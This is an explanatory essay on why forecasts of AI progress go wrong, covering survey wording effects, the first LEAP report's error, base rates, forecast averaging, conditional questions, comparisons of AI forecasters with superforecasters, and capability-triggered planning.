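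The way scientists use AI partly supports this view. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and after about a third of their requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output. If experiments take as long as before, faster reading and writing can speed up discovery only to a limited extent. Yet 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most, and all three authors work for OpenAI.

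The other explanation is that the effects will stay small until AI can do nearly all of a job and then grow very quickly. In the one-hour example, an agent whose work takes 30 minutes to check saves no time until its success rate passes 58%, and every improvement after that saves more. A company might ignore several generations of models and then adopt the next one almost everywhere. Computers went through a milder delay of this kind. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth then sped up in the mid-1990s.

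Most forecasters who expect rapid change think it will begin in AI research, which wouldn't have to wait for ordinary firms to adopt anything. Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones, which also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine found that even the people most worried about AI usually think the extreme risks are a few years away. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents, the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. But they still thought they were better than AI at choosing what to research, and people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

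Small effects today are weak evidence against rapid change, because they are likely both if AI is spreading slowly and if rapid change is coming after a delay. Suppose the small effects seen in 2026 had a 95% chance of occurring under slow diffusion and a 70% chance under delayed rapid change. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should then lower their probability of rapid change only from 50% to 42%.

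Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks may distinguish between the two explanations sooner than national statistics will. If the 80% horizon stays near a quarter of an hour while the 50% horizon keeps doubling, people will still have to check nearly everything, and AI's practical effects will probably keep growing slowly. If the 80% horizon also starts doubling every few months, researchers could hand over whole tasks instead of supervising them, and forecasts based on today's small effects would be far too low.

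## Would better forecasters or better questions solve the problem?

The wording of a question can move the answer by decades, so some forecasting errors begin before anyone looks at the evidence on AI. Forecasters also need to be good at judging probabilities, and knowing a lot about AI doesn't give them that skill.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways in its 2016 survey, and Alexander quotes both. One question was when machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, which came at the end of a list of questions about particular jobs, was when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. Later surveys kept both versions, and Sarma and colleagues give the results for 2022 and 2023.

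| Survey | Median date, every task | Median date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers moved their date for "every task" 13 years earlier. The gap between the two wordings was at least five times that change in both surveys.

The answers about tasks and occupations are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The question was about what machines could do, even if companies left them unused or customers preferred a human nurse or judge. But Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and many respondents may have read it the same way. The list of jobs may also have reminded them of work that seemed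 especially hard to automate. The medians alone can't show which explanation is right.

Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of mastering an image-classification task, the answer was 2020, but when it asked for the chance of this happening by 2026, the answer was also 50%. If the chance of success is the same each year until it happens, a 50% chance within four years implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(10/4), or about 82%, within ten. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can shift forecasts of human-level AI by 10 to 15 years, even when its definition stays the same.

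Alexander's explanation is that most of the researchers had never considered these questions in those terms. They worked on computer vision or robot arms, had no detailed model of when human-level AI would arrive, and had to form an opinion on the spot. Small changes in wording can easily sway an opinion like that.

The format matters even more for very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, respondents put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this result as a warning about wording in general. One of the institute's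 researchers replied that it mostly reflects the difficulty of expressing tiny probabilities. That seems right, and wording is unlikely to have nearly as large an effect on a question with an answer near 50%.

Low response rates are another reason for doubt. About 21% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2016 replied, and 17% in 2022. If half of the 2022 respondents expected a milestone by some date, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 8.5% to 91.5%, depending on what those who didn't reply thought. The true share is probably much closer to half, but people who expect AI to change the world soon may be more likely than others to answer a survey about it, or less likely because they are too busy.

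### What the first LEAP report got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) published its first report in November 2025. The survey had asked experts what percentage of the panellists would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario of AI progress as the best match at the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally described the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match that scenario, which the experts hadn't been asked to estimate.

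A percentage of people differs from a probability. The three imaginary experts in this table all give the same answer to the survey's question.

| Chance the expert gives to rapid progress | Share of the panel who would say "rapid" if it happened | Share who would say "rapid" if it didn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| 0% | Any | 24% | 24% |

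The third expert is certain that rapid progress won't happen but thinks a quarter of the panel will be wrong about it. The second could also reasonably have answered 10%, since that is the most likely result and 24% is the average over both possibilities.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake, and within about a month the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the uncorrected report are still online. But the correction can't fix the panellists' answers. The institute had confused the two questions, so some of the panellists probably had too, and at least one later said so.

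The institute had a good reason to ask its question indirectly, because a prediction of how a panel will vote can be scored by counting the votes, while an opinion about whether progress was "rapid" can't be scored. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends a related method, reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements. A survey could ask experts separately what they believe and how they expect the panel to vote. Readers mostly want to know what the experts believe, although only the vote predictions could be scored.

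Another objection in the forum post is that the scenarios may have made large advances seem like the minimum. None of them had progress stalling, and even the "slow" one has AI doing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee. The institute's researcher answered that panellists were choosing the closest match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The institute could test for this effect of the scenarios by giving a random half of the panel a version with a slower one. The researcher says LEAP does include tests of framing.

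Vague milestones need precise criteria, but those criteria can make the forecast date depend on a minor task. Alexander describes two popular Metaculus questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system to pass the SAT, an American university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one includes expert-level questions on any subject, programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Judges can check each item, but the milestone isn't reached until every item is met. If four requirements each had an independent 80% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of all four would be only 41%. Trouble with the Lego task alone could delay the milestone until years after AI had transformed office work.

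### Why knowing AI isn't enough

Forecasting seems to be a skill of its own. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, cites growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. In two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, it found that intelligence tests taken beforehand consistently predicted who would do well. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

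An AI researcher's training helps them judge whether a method could work, but it doesn't necessarily help them estimate how often promising methods take longer than planned, or decide whether to express their confidence as 70% or 90%. Superforecasters also seem to put more effort into each answer. In LEAP's first three surveys, 47% of their written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

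Forecasting skill has so far been less useful for AI than for world events. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Todd found that they also did worse on AI in the 18 months to October 2026. He suggests that it would have worked well to expect whatever company leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months. Such a rule is easy to devise in hindsight, and nobody knows whether it will keep working.

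One likely reason is the method that serves superforecasters so well elsewhere. They usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, then adjust it slightly for the case at hand. Laplace's rule of succession, the formula that Grilo used as a baseline for Metaculus, is a simple version. If an event has occurred in *s* of the last *n* periods, the rule puts its chance in the next one at

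(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose that a certain type of AI breakthrough has occurred in two of the last 20 quarters, both within the past year. Using all 20 quarters, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/22, or 14%, chance of another next quarter. Using only the last four, it gives 3/6, or 50%. The longer record is better if the rate of breakthroughs has stayed the same, because it contains more evidence, but most of that evidence is out of date if the rate has risen.

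The Millennium Prize Problems may be a real example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. Mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years since the list appeared, or about 4% a year. The forecast is close to that historical rate, though the forecasters may have reached it in some other way. Anthropic's mathematician released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a few months later.

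Astral Codex Ten, which discussed the problem with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says AI may be an exception to the usual pattern in forecasting. Forecasts based on a big idea, such as scaling laws, have tended to beat those based on carefully adjusting past rates, which is usually the better method. Not everyone the blog spoke to agreed that anything unusual was happening. AI capabilities are closely related, so the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 could be one large error rather than several independent ones. The next few years might bring the opposite error, and forecasters who now abandon base rates would overestimate progress if it slowed.

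People who combine both skills might do better, as Metaculus's small early set of AI questions hinted.

### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement?

The LEAP researchers split the variation in experts' forecasts into each expert's own uncertainty, shown by the range of outcomes they consider possible, and disagreement between experts, shown by how far apart their central estimates are. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

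The split works by adding variances, which are squared standard deviations. For example, one expert might expect a benchmark score of 40% and another 60%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two central estimates are each 10 points from their average, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, so the combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 14 points.

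If the two resolved their disagreement completely, only the first 100 of variance would remain, and the standard deviation would fall from 14 points to 10. On LEAP's figures, perfect agreement would leave 49% of the variance, which is about 70% of the original standard deviation. Finding out which experts are right would therefore help, but most of the spread would remain if the experts describe their own uncertainty correctly.

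The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences between groups were rarely statistically significant, so inviting more or fewer economists to a survey wouldn't fix its forecasts.

A wide range of opinion also doesn't guarantee that the typical opinion is accurate. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and only 23% expected a score of 90% or more. The question covered FrontierMath's three easier tiers. GPT-6 Astra has since solved almost all of the hardest tier, so the median forecast already looks too low.

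### Tested causes and plausible ones

Of these explanations, the effect of wording has the strongest support, because comparable groups of survey respondents gave different answers to different versions of the same question. There is also direct evidence that forecasting skill persists. The idea that base rates make AI forecasts worse fits the record, but as far as the evidence here shows, nobody has tested it by training some forecasters to use base rates on AI and others to ignore them.

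A weaker possible explanation is that forecasters protect their reputations. Alexander recalls "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, who noticed that people always seem to expect transformative AI in about 30 years. A forecast that far out still interests an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired before it can be checked. It also lets a researcher show support for the field without seeming to expect miracles. The same fear of seeming extreme could make forecasts of fast progress too cautious.

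The surveys only partly fit this explanation, because the predicted dates slipped between 2016 and 2022 by about half as much as Platt's law would imply. Honest ignorance could also produce that pattern. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking some researchers to answer publicly and others anonymously. If the anonymous answers were bolder, reputation would be part of the cause.

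### What the remedies can do

Averaging is the cheapest remedy. Suppose five people give an event chances of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five Brier scores | 0.555 | 0.155 |
| Brier score of the average forecast (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.065 | 0.065 |

The gain is the same in both cases because it equals the variance of the five forecasts. Averaging therefore never does worse than the typical member of the group, and it helps most when forecasters disagree. But averaging can't remove an error they share, so if the event had a 90% chance, the average of 30% would still be a bad forecast. The pooled forecasts in the 2022 tournament missed the AI results in roughly this way.

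Shorter horizons also help, as the AI Digest's one-year benchmark forecasts suggest, but governments want to know about the next decade. Someone who predicts next year's scores well may have no special insight into 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the relationship between short-run accuracy and accuracy over five to eight years as an open question, which it hopes to answer when its 2030 questions resolve.

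Frequent rescoring shows whether events are running ahead of a forecast before its final date arrives. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to a preliminary 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Stretching the scenario's timetable to match the new estimate puts superintelligence at about November 2028, rather than about mid-2029 under the old one. Readers can follow such changes only because the scenario contained so many specific numbers. But rescoring is less useful if the things that are easy to score, such as benchmarks and revenue, differ from what matters most.

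Conditional questions are about what will happen if something else happens first. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because officials can't learn from a bare forecast whether their own decisions would change the outcome. The answers can also show what people disagree about. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth under three speeds of AI progress. With slow progress, all the groups expected essentially no extra growth. With moderate progress, they expected an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry's specialists expected growth above 4% a year. Much of the disagreement about AI's economic effects would therefore remain even if everyone agreed on how fast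 the technology will improve.

Most conditional forecasts are never scored, because the condition doesn't come true. If 20 questions each depend on a condition with an independent 10% chance, on average two can be scored, and there is a 12% chance that none can. People also tend to misread the answers as claims about cause and effect. Suppose a question asks whether serious AI accidents will increase if Congress passes a safety law. Congress is most likely to act when accidents are already increasing, so "yes" could be correct even if the law prevents some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with sets of conditional questions about AI from 2022 to 2023, but such questions have a much shorter record than ordinary ones.

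When a forecaster publishes a model, other people can find the faulty part. Cotra set out her assumptions in Biological Anchors, so *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* could trace most of the apparent error to one of them, the rate of algorithmic progress. That analysis came about five years later, too late for anyone who had relied on the original date. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to challenge the assumptions of influential models much earlier, as climate scientists and economists do with theirs.

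### Have AI forecasters caught up?

If people forecast AI progress badly, perhaps AI systems can do it better. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and its "market" questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

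The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several language models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%. The test found no clear difference between these systems and the superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

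*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams, which research has shown to be more accurate than individuals. The AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A system that copies market prices can appear skilful without adding any information to them.

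Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objections are reasonable. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should address the first objection. Good Judgment doubts that one more round will be enough, because AI systems will keep improving after it ends.

Metaculus has a more recent human baseline. It compared teams of its best forecasters ("Pros") with teams of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The Pros won every time, although one of the margins was small enough to be due to chance. In May 2026 the Pros still led individual bots on its running leaderboard. Metaculus projected that simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. It is wary of studies that test AI on questions with known answers, because a model may have seen the answer in training or found it through a search.

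On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Several bots took part, so one might win partly by luck. These results suggest that the best AI systems are close to strong human forecasters on general questions, but it is still unclear how they compare with a team of the very best human forecasters.

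This rapid improvement surprised the superforecasters themselves. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a LEAP survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI may have matched the baseline only five months later. The question hasn't resolved, because AI has to beat the baseline, not just match it, but the later dates now look unlikely. Many of the superforecasters argued that a win on this test would mean little.

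### Would they be any better at forecasting AI?

Success at forecasting general questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict AI progress. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved ForecastBench questions in March 2026 leaned towards short horizons and data series. An AI can be excellent at predicting next month's inflation and still be unable to predict when machines will automate research.

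Matching superforecasters' accuracy is also weak evidence of skill at predicting AI, since they underestimated its progress more than specialists did. AI forecasters appear to make the same mistake, as the 5% chance for a Millennium problem came from top AI forecasters as well as human ones. Astral Codex Ten asked the institute's experts whether a forecasting AI would improve if told to adopt the views of people who expect fast progress. They said it just gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what those views imply.

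A language model has a further handicap in forecasting AI progress, because its training data end before the newest models appear. It has to get information about them through searches, and most of its training data describe weaker systems. Good search may compensate for this, but the model's accuracy in forecasting elections or share prices won't show whether it does.

About a year ago the institute found that AI systems also did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. They can then check the AI's answer against many versions of the same history, though a game is much simpler than the AI industry.

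A direct test would be to ask AI systems, superforecasters and AI researchers the same several hundred questions about AI progress on the same day and score each group separately. The test could also include simple trend extrapolations, because a sophisticated forecaster that can't beat them adds little. Testing forecasts beyond the short run would still take years.

### Planning without a date

Some decisions don't require experts to agree on a date. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above *C*/*L*. A $1 billion precaution against a $20 billion loss is therefore worth buying at any chance above 5%. Two experts who put the chance at 15% and 60% disagree strongly about AI, but both should support the precaution. The rule requires believable estimates of the loss and of how well the precaution works, and nobody has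 either for the most extreme risks.

Planning for several scenarios reduces the need for exact probabilities. Sarma and colleagues compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They suggest choosing scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have received too little preparation, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years. But preparation costs money, and a government with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, which depends partly on how likely that scenario is.

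Another approach ties precautions to measured abilities. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners rethink their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Similarly, help for displaced workers could grow when job losses appear in the data. Such rules are attractive because they work whether an ability arrives in 2027 or 2040.

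They still depend on a forecast of speed, because precautions take time to put in place. If a time horizon of *D* hours would be dangerous, a precaution takes *m* months to prepare and horizons double every *T* months, work has to begin when the horizon reaches

*D* / 2^(*m*/*T*).

Suppose that the dangerous level is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and that preparation takes a year. Preparation should then start at a horizon of about 51 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, about 21 hours if it doubles every four months, and about 10 hours if it doubles every three. The 21-hour trigger is above the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably before it added longer tasks. A developer can also end up just below its own trigger, as Anthropic did with its threshold for research acceleration.
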